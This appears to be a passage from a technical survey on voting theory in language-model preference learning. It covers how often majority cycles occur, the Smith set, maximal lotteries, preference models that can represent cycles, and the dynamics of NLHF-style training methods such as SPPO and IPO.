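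Continuity at one half means that a very narrow loss scores almost the same as a tie. The example with doubled losses depends on this, because the fourth response is attractive only if losing with 49% carries a small penalty. Suppose instead that every win scores 1 and every loss scores −2, however narrow. The fourth response then scores −2 each time, while responses in the cycle score −1/3 on average. Shi and colleagues prove that step payoffs like these always keep the solution inside the Smith set, even though wins and losses don't balance. The balance condition is therefore necessary only for payoffs that are continuous at one half.

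A learned preference model is balanced if its predicted probabilities that people prefer y to y′ and that they prefer y′ to y add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use don't guarantee this. A developer can fix it by querying the model in both orders, subtracting the second prediction from 1 and averaging the result with the first. If the corrected predictions also get every majority's direction right, the solution stays inside the true Smith set even if the predicted sizes of the majorities are wrong, though the probabilities within the set still depend on those sizes.

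## How often cycles occur and how large the Smith set becomes

All Smith-consistent rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so much of the difference between returning a set, a single winner or a lottery matters only when real preferences form cycles at the top. In mathematical models, such cycles are almost certain once there are enough responses. But in the largest recent study of public elections, more than 99% had a Condorcet winner.

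### Short lists

There are six ways to rank three responses, so a population's opinions about them can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, treating every division of opinion as equally likely, and found that about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact figure for large populations as 1/16.

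The more common model is impartial culture, in which each annotator independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Three annotators ranking three responses then form a cycle only if their rankings are the three rotations of a single order, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. With very many annotators, the figure rises to 8.8%. For four responses, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 11% with three annotators and about 18% with very many.

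Close contests make cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) studies impartial culture with a large electorate in which every pair of options is almost tied. Each majority then behaves like an independent coin flip. The three majorities among three options have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. With four options, there is no Condorcet winner half the time. Language models often produce several responses of nearly equal quality to the same prompt, so this case may be more relevant to them than the 6% figure.

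### Long lists

Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture with at least three annotators, the chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses, n, grows. The case of three annotators shows why. Any three responses have a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, and groups that share no responses form cycles independently. A list of 100 responses can be split into 33 such groups, with one response left over, so the chance of avoiding every cycle is at most (17/18)^33, or about 15%. For 1,000 responses, it is at most about five in a billion.

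A Condorcet winner would settle the choice even if the responses below it formed cycles, but one becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that with 2k − 1 annotators, the probability is approximately a constant times n^(−(k−1)/k). For three annotators this is 2.78/√n, which gives 28% for 100 responses, 9% for 1,000 and 3% for 10,000. With more annotators the exponent moves toward −1, so the probability falls faster as n grows.

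The square root comes from how highly a response must rank to win. Suppose a response is in the top fraction x₁ of the first annotator's ranking, x₂ of the second's and x₃ of the third's. A rival beats it if at least two annotators rank the rival higher. For small fractions, the probability of this is about x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. To have a good chance of beating all its rivals, the response needs this sum to be no more than about 1/n, so each fraction must typically be about 1/√n. The probability that all three annotators rank a given response that high is of order n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could win, so the probability that one of them does is of order n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

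Berchenko and Liu showed in October 2026 that, in the same setting, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches 1 as the number of responses, n, grows. This holds for any fixed odd number of annotators from three upward. Small and medium-sized Smith sets are much rarer than a Condorcet winner. With three annotators, the probability that the set has exactly three members falls as n^(−3/2), and the probability that it contains exactly half the responses falls exponentially.

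The exceptions are mostly of two kinds. Either there is a Condorcet winner, or one response loses to all the others and the Smith set contains everything else. Both are equally likely, because reversing every ranking turns a Condorcet winner into a response that always loses, and impartial culture makes the reversed rankings just as probable. For three annotators, Sauermann's constant then gives these approximate figures:

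| Responses | Condorcet winner | All but one response | Every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.4% |

Colin Bell proved in 1981 that even with very many voters, the Smith set almost always contains every option when the number of options is large enough.

If the Smith set contains every response, it excludes nothing, and every rule is Smith-consistent, even one that picks the first response alphabetically. Under impartial culture this result is defensible, because the rankings are random and no response is better than any other. A rule that narrowed 10,000 responses to three would be selecting on noise. The theorem therefore counts against the Smith set as a training target only if real preferences resemble impartial culture in the relevant ways.

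### Responses of unequal quality

Liu and colleagues relax the assumption that all responses are equally good by using the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give impartial culture. Liu and colleagues prove that if all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, a cycle still becomes almost certain and the chance of a Condorcet winner falls at Sauermann's rate, up to logarithmic factors. That chance still goes to zero even if a small enough minority, such as one annotator in five, ranks the responses in any way.

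The bounds on the weights matter more as the list of responses grows. Suppose one response has weight 9 and 999 others have weight 1. Then 90% of the population prefers the first response to any given rival. But in a panel of three annotators, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two prefer a given rival, so on average about 28 of the 999 rivals beat it. To keep its chance of losing to at least one rival below 5%, about 99.6% of the population would have to prefer it to each rival. This share approaches 100% as the list grows, so fixed bounds on the weights eventually exclude such a response.

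More annotators would also solve the problem. With 25 annotators instead of three, the chance that any of the 999 rivals beats the 90% response is below 0.02%. The theorem doesn't cover this because it holds the number of annotators fixed while the list grows without limit.

Another reason to read the theorem narrowly is that the cycles arise only among the majorities of a small panel. In the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight, so the population's preferences contain no cycles and a scalar reward describes them perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models will fail to represent human preferences, but for populations that follow the Luce model, their result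 is a better argument for using more annotators than for abandoning reward models.

Other populations have real cycles, and impartial culture is not the worst case. Sauermann finds the distribution of rankings that makes a Condorcet winner least likely. In this distribution, all rotations of a single ranking are equally common, where a rotation moves some responses from the top to the bottom without changing their order. With three annotators and 100 responses, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 3%, compared with 28% under impartial culture. The population itself has a cycle in which 99% of people prefer each response to the next. People are unlikely to disagree in such a regular way. Sauermann expects real choices to produce winners far more often than impartial culture does, because some options are usually better than others.

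### Opinions along a single scale

Cycles cannot occur if everybody's preferences are single-peaked. This means that the responses can be placed on a line, such as from cautious to blunt, so that each person has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that the median person's favourite is then a Condorcet winner if the number of people is odd.

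To see why there are no cycles, take any three responses and call them left, middle and right. Nobody ranks the middle one last. If a majority prefers left to middle, everyone in that majority must rank right last, so they also prefer left to right, and left beats both of the others. If a majority prefers right to middle, right beats both by the same reasoning. If neither is true and there are no ties, middle beats both. One of the three always beats the other two, so there is no cycle.

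In the basic-income example, only group C has preferences that aren't single-peaked, and part of the group is enough to produce the cycle. If nearly two thirds of group C ranked y2 above y1 instead, those annotators' preferences would be single-peaked, but slightly more than 50% of all annotators would still prefer y1 to y2 and the cycle would remain.

In a closely divided population, even fewer exceptions are enough to create a cycle. Suppose 49.9% rank the responses left, middle, right, another 49.9% rank them middle, right, left, and the remaining 0.2% rank them right, left, middle. Only the last group breaks the condition, but left now beats middle with 50.1%, middle beats right with 99.8%, and right beats left with 50.1%.

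Real responses also differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone and how much they hedge. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the guarantee fails in two or more dimensions. Suppose every point in the space is an available option and people prefer options closer to their own ideal point. Unless the ideal points are unusually symmetric, a chain of majority wins leads from any option to any other, so the Smith set again contains every option. A finite pool of responses need not behave this way, but the result shows that large cycles don't require random preferences.

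### Elections and polls

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 ranked elections and more than 20,000 small polls from a free internet service:

| Source | Number | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
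| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

(The averages for the internet polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

Only 16 of the 1,936 public elections had no Condorcet winner. In the two American cases, the cycle depended on a small number of votes. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The other two candidates lost to all three, so the Smith set contained three of the five candidates. If eight people who preferred Worlobah to Arab had changed their minds, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

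Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule picked the same winner in all 16 of these elections, ties aside, so the choice of rule for breaking a cycle mattered little. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) also reports that voting paradoxes often occur much less frequently in elections than models such as impartial culture predict.

The internet polls resemble annotation more closely because they have few voters and many options, and a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. Some of these cases must be ties, which are common in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) makes it possible to separate ties from cycles in a varied collection that also includes sports results and rankings of cities. In that collection, 86% of elections have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties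 with some others but never loses. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to at least one other, which guarantees a cycle. For the city rankings alone, the figures are 37%, 28% and 35%. Cycles are therefore rare when large electorates choose among a few candidates, but not in every kind of ranking.

### The missing measurements

Few, if any, published studies seem to measure how often majority cycles occur in human judgements of language model responses. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study of an election to support their claim that cyclic preferences appear in real-world data. Researchers have also built artificial datasets with cycles. For example, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does this by combining ratings on different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test for language models, but its "voters" are performance metrics, not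 people.

Common ways of collecting data make the question hard to answer. If only one person judges each pair, there is no majority to measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of responses is also usually small, so the theorems about long lists have little relevance to the comparisons people actually make. They are more relevant to the much larger set of responses a model could produce.

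CoVal and the Habermas Machine data both record people's full rankings, so they could help show how often cycles occur. A study of either would need a baseline. If five people ranked four statements at random, there would be no Condorcet winner 14% of the time, so a rate near 14% in the Habermas Machine data would not be evidence of structured disagreement.

### False cycles and hidden cycles

A cycle that exists in the population may not appear in a small panel. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators each rank all the responses in the basic-income example. The cycle among y1, y2 and y3 appears only if one annotator comes from each of the three groups, which happens 22% of the time. Otherwise at least two come from the same group, and that group's favourite looks like a Condorcet winner. With 25 annotators the cycle appears 81% of the time, and with 101 it appears 98% of the time.

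Sparse labels can also create cycles that the population doesn't have. Suppose 60% of people prefer a first response to a second, 60% prefer the second to a third, and 69% prefer the first to the third. These figures fit the Bradley–Terry model and contain no cycle. But if a different person judges each pair once, the three labels form a cycle 22% of the time. For y1, y2 and y3, which do form a cycle in the population, the labels form one 33% of the time. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from these labels about whether the population's preferences on a single prompt are cyclic. To interpret the overall rate of cycles across many prompts, the developer would have to know how evenly people were split on each pair.

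The Smith set is especially sensitive to false cycles. Suppose the true majorities rank 100 responses from first to last, so the Smith set contains only the first. If sampling error makes the 60th response appear to beat the first, the set grows to 60 members, because a chain of wins now leads from the first response down to the 60th and back. Rules that discard the weakest win in a cycle, such as Split Cycle, usually correct this kind of error, since a false majority tends to be narrow.

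Missing comparisons have a similar effect if the developer treats them as ties, because a response that ties with any member of the Smith set is also in the set. If annotators compare only 1% of the pairs in a long list, the Smith set will almost always be the whole list, whatever people prefer. Filling the gaps with a preference model's predictions avoids this, but errors in the model can then create or hide cycles.

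### How many comparisons the Smith set needs

The number of comparisons required depends mainly on the margins. About 2 ln(1/δ)/d² independent judgements are enough to find the direction of a majority with margin d, with at most a probability δ of being wrong. In the basic-income example, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any error across the ten pairs can allow 0.5% for each. Finding the direction of the majority then takes about 82 judgements for y1 over y2, where the margin is 0.36, and about 265 for y3 over y1, where it is 0.20. A margin of 0.02 would require more than 26,000.

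Checking every pair is impractical for long lists. With 1,000 responses, margins of 0.20 and the same overall error, this method would need about 400 million judgements. Most research on reducing this number is about dueling bandit algorithms, which use the noisy results so far to choose which two options to compare next.

Early work in this field mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner existed and tried to find it. Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, dropped this assumption and developed algorithms for sets that always exist, including the Smith set, the uncovered set and the Banks set. The algorithms keep a range of plausible values for each preference probability and use the optimistic end of each range to decide what to compare. Their performance measure is regret, the accumulated loss from comparing options outside the target set. According to *Preference-based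 Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of the field, the regret after T comparisons of K options grows in the worst case as K² log T, where the K² reflects the number of pairs.

Researchers have made more progress on finding a Condorcet winner. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) noted that the best known guarantees grew at least with the square of the number of options. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives an algorithm that often does much better, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm can identify the winner either by showing that it beats every other option or by showing that every other option loses to something.

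Suppose the winner beats a rival in only 51% of judgements, but a third response beats that rival in 80%. At a 5% error rate, confirming the first result takes about 15,000 judgements, while confirming the second takes about 17 and is enough to rule the rival out. But the algorithm first has to find the strong opponent, which may be one of a thousand responses. Saad and colleagues show that the best strategy balances the number of judgements used to search for stronger opponents against the number used to confirm the losses it finds.

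This shortcut doesn't work for the Smith set. When there is a cycle at the top, every member of the set also loses to something, so a single loss doesn't exclude a response. The developer must show that every response outside the set loses to every member. With n responses and s members, that means confirming s(n − s) wins, or 250,000 for 1,000 responses and a Smith set of 500. By contrast, a single loop of 1,000 wins through all the responses shows that the set contains the whole list. Once a developer knows which pairs to check, confirming the Smith set therefore takes the fewest comparisons when it contains either one response or all of them.

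### Consistent orderings behind incoherent choices

Even with enough data to establish that a cycle is real, it may be unclear whether individuals are inconsistent or several consistent groups disagree. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the second explanation to language models, whose choices sometimes form cycles. They suggest that each model may combine several orderings, much as a population does, whereas researchers usually treat these cycles as noise around a single ordering.

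Seven models chose between two items at a time from lists of 50. In two factual tasks, they compared the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, they decided which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should kill, a question from the Moral Machine experiment. The models judged each pair repeatedly, with four wordings and the items in both orders.

Their first test checks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. Any model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise meets this condition. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated it by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

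However, a violation can occur without a cycle. Probabilities of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C break the condition, but A still beats both B and C. A single ordering could also produce violations if the noise were greater for some items than for others.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own chance of choosing at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs withheld from the fit at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did, with the largest improvements on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

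Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. One ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. A second, which protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and the remaining 15% followed a third pattern. This is evidence of disagreement that an average would conceal, but not of a majority cycle. If more than half of a population holds the same ordering and applies it without error, that ordering determines every majority, so no cycle can occur. The groups in the basic-income example can produce a cycle because the largest has only 40%.

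The mixture also produced several orderings in factual tasks, where differences in values cannot explain them. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is actually 19th. The researchers interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across items, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist.

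If the preference probabilities around a three-way loop add up to more than 2, some individual choices must be inconsistent, because consistent people can't produce a total above 2. A total of 2 or less could come from inconsistent choices or from consistent people who disagree with each other. To find out which, a developer would need to have the same people judge all the responses, ideally more than once. In the basic-income example, each person's answers would then form a consistent ranking, and the data would show the three groups.

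## Training a language model toward a set or a lottery

A computer can quickly find the maximal lottery over five responses when the preference probabilities are known, but a language model can produce more responses than anyone could list or compare. A developer therefore has to learn a preference model from a sample of comparisons and use its predictions to train a policy. The Smith-set theorems assume that the predictions are accurate, that training reaches the equilibrium, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but real training rarely meets all three conditions.

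### Preference models that can represent a cycle

The most direct kind of preference model is a language model that takes two responses together as input, but comparing every pair among 1,000 responses requires about half a million evaluations. A reward model scores each response separately, so it needs only 1,000 evaluations, but it cannot represent a cycle.

The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, also reads each response only once. It assigns each response a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional version, if one response has the vector (a, b) and another has (c, d), the log-odds that people prefer the first are

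s = ad − bc

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two predictions for a pair add to 1. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every response, so that s becomes a − c, the difference between two scores.

The vectors (1, 0) for y1, (0, 0.75) for y2 and (−1.25, −0.41) for y3 reproduce the cycle in the basic-income example. They give log-odds of 0.75 for y1 over y2, 0.94 for y2 over y3 and 0.41 for y3 over y1, or probabilities of 68%, 72% and 60%. The preferences form a cycle because each response beats any other whose vector is less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, and the three vectors are spread around the full circle.

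Two dimensions cannot represent the whole example. Response y4 does as well as y3 against y1 and y2, and those two results determine both numbers in its vector, so it gets the same vector as y3. The model then predicts an even split between y3 and y4, although everybody prefers y3 to y4. Larger versions add more pairs of numbers and sum their contributions to s. With enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any table of log-odds.

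To test this, the researchers built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a loop when each pair is compared on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on truthfulness. Each dataset contained 216 to 363 instances. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly.

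A single score can agree with at most two of the three preferences in such a loop, or 67%, so the result mainly confirms that the model can represent these loops, as the theory predicts. The researchers created the loops by switching criteria, so the result is not evidence that people's majority preferences form cycles.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With the small language model Gemma 2B as its base, it scored 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrained both kinds of model and reported 81.0% and 79.8%, so most of the original advantage may have come from details of training.

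In all twelve comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses, policies trained with the General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate than those trained with Bradley–Terry. Much of this apparent improvement came from longer answers, since the same policies had a lower win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons after a correction for length.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

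Huang and colleagues split preferences into a ranking and a cycle. In their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the log-odds for a pair are

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′)

where r is an ordinary scalar reward and c is a General Preference Model. The theory behind the split defines a response's reward as its average log-odds against all responses, itself included, and assigns whatever remains to the cyclic part.

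For y1, y2 and y3 alone, the rewards are 0.12, 0.06 and −0.18. The remainder is exactly 0.70 for each step of the cycle, which corresponds to a majority of about 67%. The preferences among these three responses therefore combine a mild ranking, with y1 first, and a cycle very close to the one that Condorcet's equal thirds produce.

The reason for the split is that a response may beat every member of a cycle. A two-dimensional General Preference Model cannot represent this, because everything that a response beats must lie within half a turn of it, and a cycle doesn't fit into half a turn. A separate reward can give the dominant response a high score. Huang and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of dimensions guarantees that a dominant response can be represented, but the proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. If those vectors can also be chosen, their own four-dimensional construction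 can represent a dominant response for a cycle of any length.

Their cyclic data also came from UltraFeedback ratings, with a different criterion for each step of the loop. They added a fourth response that beat the other three on all of these criteria. Accuracy rose in two stages, first from 50% to 75% and then toward 100%. A model reaches 75% by learning the three pairs that include the dominant response and guessing the other three. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy than a four-dimensional General Preference Model. The two-dimensional version never learned the cycle.

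The hybrid model's gains were small on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. With Gemma 2B, it averaged 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 71.0%, and the other two both averaged 70.1%. The separation between the ranking and the cyclic part was also incomplete. It requires the vectors in the cyclic part to average zero, and in a trained model they did not, so that part probably contained some of the ranking too.

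### Predictions that do not add up to one

Both of these models treat the two responses in a pair symmetrically, but models that read the responses together often favour one position. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that their predictions remain highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order during training. Shi and colleagues warn about models whose two predictions for a pair need not add up to 1, and the model in the original work on Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is one of these.

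A preference model's bias toward the first response can move the solution outside the Smith set by changing the game's payoffs. Suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle by two-thirds majorities, and each beats a fourth response with a 51% majority. The preference model adds five percentage points to whichever response comes first, and the developer always puts the policy's response first. Identical responses still count as an even split.

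If the opponent draws evenly from the cycle, a policy that gives one of the same three responses matches the opponent a third of the time. It gets no bonus when they match, so its predicted win rate is 53.3%. The fourth response never matches, so it always gets the bonus and has a predicted win rate of 54%. In equilibrium, the policy gives the fourth response 40% of the time, although it is the only one outside the Smith set. Averaging the predictions over both orders removes the bonus and restores the guarantee.

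### Self-play

NLHF describes a game between two policies, but because the game is symmetric, a developer can train a single policy by having it play against itself. Swamy and colleagues did this in 2024 with an algorithm called SPO. For each prompt, the current policy produces several responses, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats according to the preference model. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses with high rewards.

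A related method, SPPO, aims for a specific update in each round:

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η·w(y))

Here w(y) is y's win rate, the probability that people prefer y to a fresh response from the current policy, and η sets the step size. Huang and colleagues estimated the win rate from five responses per prompt.

A response's win rate, unlike a fixed reward, changes as the policy changes. If the policy gives y1, y2 and y3 equally often, their win rates are 52.7%, 51.3% and 46.0%, so the first update favours y1 and y2. As y1 becomes more common, y3's win rate rises because y3 beats y1. A larger share of y3 then raises y2's win rate, and a larger share of y2 raises y1's.

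These changes do not die out. In a three-way cycle, a response drawn from the maximal lottery wins exactly half the time against any mixture of the three responses, so the update adds η/2, on average over the lottery, to the logarithms of the policy's probabilities before rescaling. Rescaling then subtracts the logarithm of the policy's average of e^(η·w). The policy's average win rate against itself is also one half, but because the exponential function curves upward, the amount subtracted exceeds η/2 unless all the win rates are equal. Each update therefore moves the policy further from the lottery, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

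The average of the policies over all rounds still approaches the lottery. Huang and colleagues prove this for their method, DSPPO, which uses the same update but lets the preference model change from round to round. After T rounds, no opponent can gain more than a constant times 1/√T against the average policy. To use this guarantee, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation.

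DSPPO emphasises the ranking first and adds the cyclic part gradually. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part of the log-odds by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second and 42% in the third, the last round in the experiments.

With a preference model based on Gemma 2B, the third-round policy had a length-corrected win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.0% for SPPO using the same hybrid preference model and 40.1% for SPPO using Bradley–Terry. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, emphasising the cyclic part first gave worse results than weighting both parts equally throughout. These experiments support putting general quality first, but they provide little evidence about learning a lottery, because training stopped before the cyclic part reached half its full weight.

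Other methods make the latest policy converge, not just the average. Munos and colleagues proposed one, Nash-MD, when they introduced NLHF in 2023. The policy plays against a mixture of itself and the starting model, which damps the circling, and it converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues introduced EGPO, which takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then uses them to take the real step from the original policy. The policy's distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. These results assume nearly exact updates, which training a large neural network can only approximate.

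### An urn that approaches the lottery

A maximal lottery can also emerge from a stream of individual choices, without anybody estimating a table of preferences. In 2024, Brandl and Brandt described a process that uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with one of the options:

1. A randomly chosen person draws two balls and says which of the two options they prefer.
2. That option becomes the collective decision for the round.
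3. The losing ball gets the winner's label, and both balls go back into the urn.
4. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good.

On average, an option's share of the balls grows in proportion to that share multiplied by the option's expected majority margin against the option on a random ball. Self-play follows the same rule when its steps are very small. If the urn contains 44 balls for y1, 20 for y2 and 36 for y3, every option's expected margin is zero, so the shares don't change on average. Brandl and Brandt proved that if the urn is large enough and random relabelling is rare enough, the decisions over many rounds approximate a maximal lottery.

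Heymann's 2025 proposal, adaptive preference aggregation, adapts this process to AI alignment. It lets the lottery depend on the user's context, whereas a single urn has the same proportions for everybody. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest using processes of this kind to update a model continuously as a society's values change. However, the process needs a steady supply of comparisons, and a developer couldn't maintain a separate urn for every possible prompt.

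### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used SPO as the NLHF-type method in their favourite-colour experiment. They started with three copies of the model, none trained to follow instructions. They trained one as the reward model, the second with RLHF using that reward model, and the third with SPO. A program created each of the 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one simulated person, then recording that person's choice.

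With Condorcet's cycle, SPO gave the colours roughly equal shares, while RLHF settled on green alone, though green had no real advantage. Each pair of colours appeared in about 680 comparisons, so the measured majorities would typically have been off by about two percentage points. That is enough to give one colour a slightly higher reward, and RLHF then chose that colour almost every time. The same errors would change the probabilities in the maximal lottery by only a few percentage points.

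In another test, the only options were blue and red. Three of five simulated people preferred blue, and both RLHF and SPO learned to answer blue. Adding green, which everybody ranked below red, gives the population described earlier, in which RLHF learned to answer red and SPO still learned to answer blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, but this test is an easy case because green has zero probability in the lottery. In the basic-income example, removing y3 and its inferior copy y4 would raise y1's probability from 44% to 100% and lower y2's from 20% to 0%. In general, maximal lotteries satisfy only a weaker, probabilistic version of the condition.

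### What the penalty changes

The starting model, which the penalty keeps a policy close to, is known as the reference model. In NLHF, the penalty applies to both players, and Halpern and colleagues note that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference model, w(y) is y's win rate against π itself and τ is the weight of the penalty. The exponential is never zero, so every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, including those outside the Smith set.

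If the reference model gives all five responses in the basic-income example equal probability, the equilibrium is:

| Penalty weight τ | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44% | 20% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 21% | 34% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 31% | 27% | 5% | 0.2% |

The small penalty hardly matters, but the larger one reverses the order of y2 and y3 and brings back y4, which everyone ranks below y3.

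The reference model matters more when majorities are narrow. Suppose there are two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time. The lottery would always give the first response, but the equilibrium gives it only 1.1% of the time with τ at 0.1 and 2.7% with τ at 0.01.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) therefore use a weaker requirement, which they call Smith-top. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, the trained model must give every member of the Smith set a higher probability than every response outside it. Otherwise, the probability of every member must have grown more, relative to the reference model, than that of every response outside the set.

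Penalised NLHF can fail even this requirement. In the earlier example with two-thirds majorities, all four responses are in the Smith set, but the lottery gives d zero probability. If we add a fifth response, e, that loses to each of the others with 49% support, e is outside the Smith set. Its expected margin against the lottery is only −0.02, however, compared with about −0.11 for d. With a uniform reference model and τ = 0.01, the equilibrium gives e a probability of about 11% and d only 0.2%.

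### How sampling affects the result

Chen and colleagues study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model or a live opponent. Its ideal solution has the same form as the NLHF equilibrium, except that w(y) is y's win rate against the distribution the developer sampled the dataset's responses from. IPO in effect trains the policy against a fixed opponent, which the developer chooses by deciding which responses annotators compare.

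If the developer samples all responses equally often, IPO orders them by Borda score, so it can rank another response above a Condorcet winner. In the five-labeler case, 60% of labelers prefer the Condorcet winner y3 to y1, and 60% prefer it to y2, but all five prefer y1 to y2. IPO ranks y3 above y1 only if y2 makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. With more of y2 in the data, y1's unanimous wins over y2 outweigh its loss to y3.

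Chen and colleagues prove that IPO fails Smith-top under every fixed sampling distribution. A Condorcet winner may beat two rivals by a tiny margin while the first rival beats the second unanimously. If the second rival appears in the data and the margin is small enough, IPO ranks the first rival above the winner.

If the sampling can depend on the preferences, however, some distribution always satisfies Smith-top. Suppose none did. Then, by a standard result about linear inequalities, some mixture q of outsiders would win at least as often as some mixture p of Smith set members against every response. But against draws from p, p wins exactly half the time and q wins less than half, because every member beats every outsider, which is a contradiction.

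In the example with d and e, the developer could draw responses almost entirely from a, b and d in equal proportions. The win rates are then about 50% for a, b and d, 56% for c and 49% for e, so all four members of the Smith set rank above e. This protects d better than unpenalised NLHF, which gives it zero probability.

But to choose this distribution, the developer must already know a good deal about the preferences that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, for instance with dueling bandit algorithms, but leave the method to future work.

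### Oscillation when training repeats

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest model to generate responses for the next set of comparisons. They may also update the reference model. Chen and colleagues describe these choices with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The second, α, measures how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference replaced by the current policy every round.

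With λ at 1 and α at 0, the policy stays the same from one round to the next only if it is the penalised NLHF equilibrium. Repeated IPO therefore has a sensible target, but it may never reach it. For a cycle of three responses in which every majority is ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating around the even mixture if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

In Condorcet's example, a is one sixth. If all responses come from the current policy and the reference is fixed, the policy oscillates when τ is below about 0.096. Taking half the responses from a fixed source lowers this threshold to 0.048. If α is 1, the condition holds for any τ as long as some responses come from the current policy. SPPO's ideal update is this case, which agrees with the earlier result that each step moves the policy away from the lottery.

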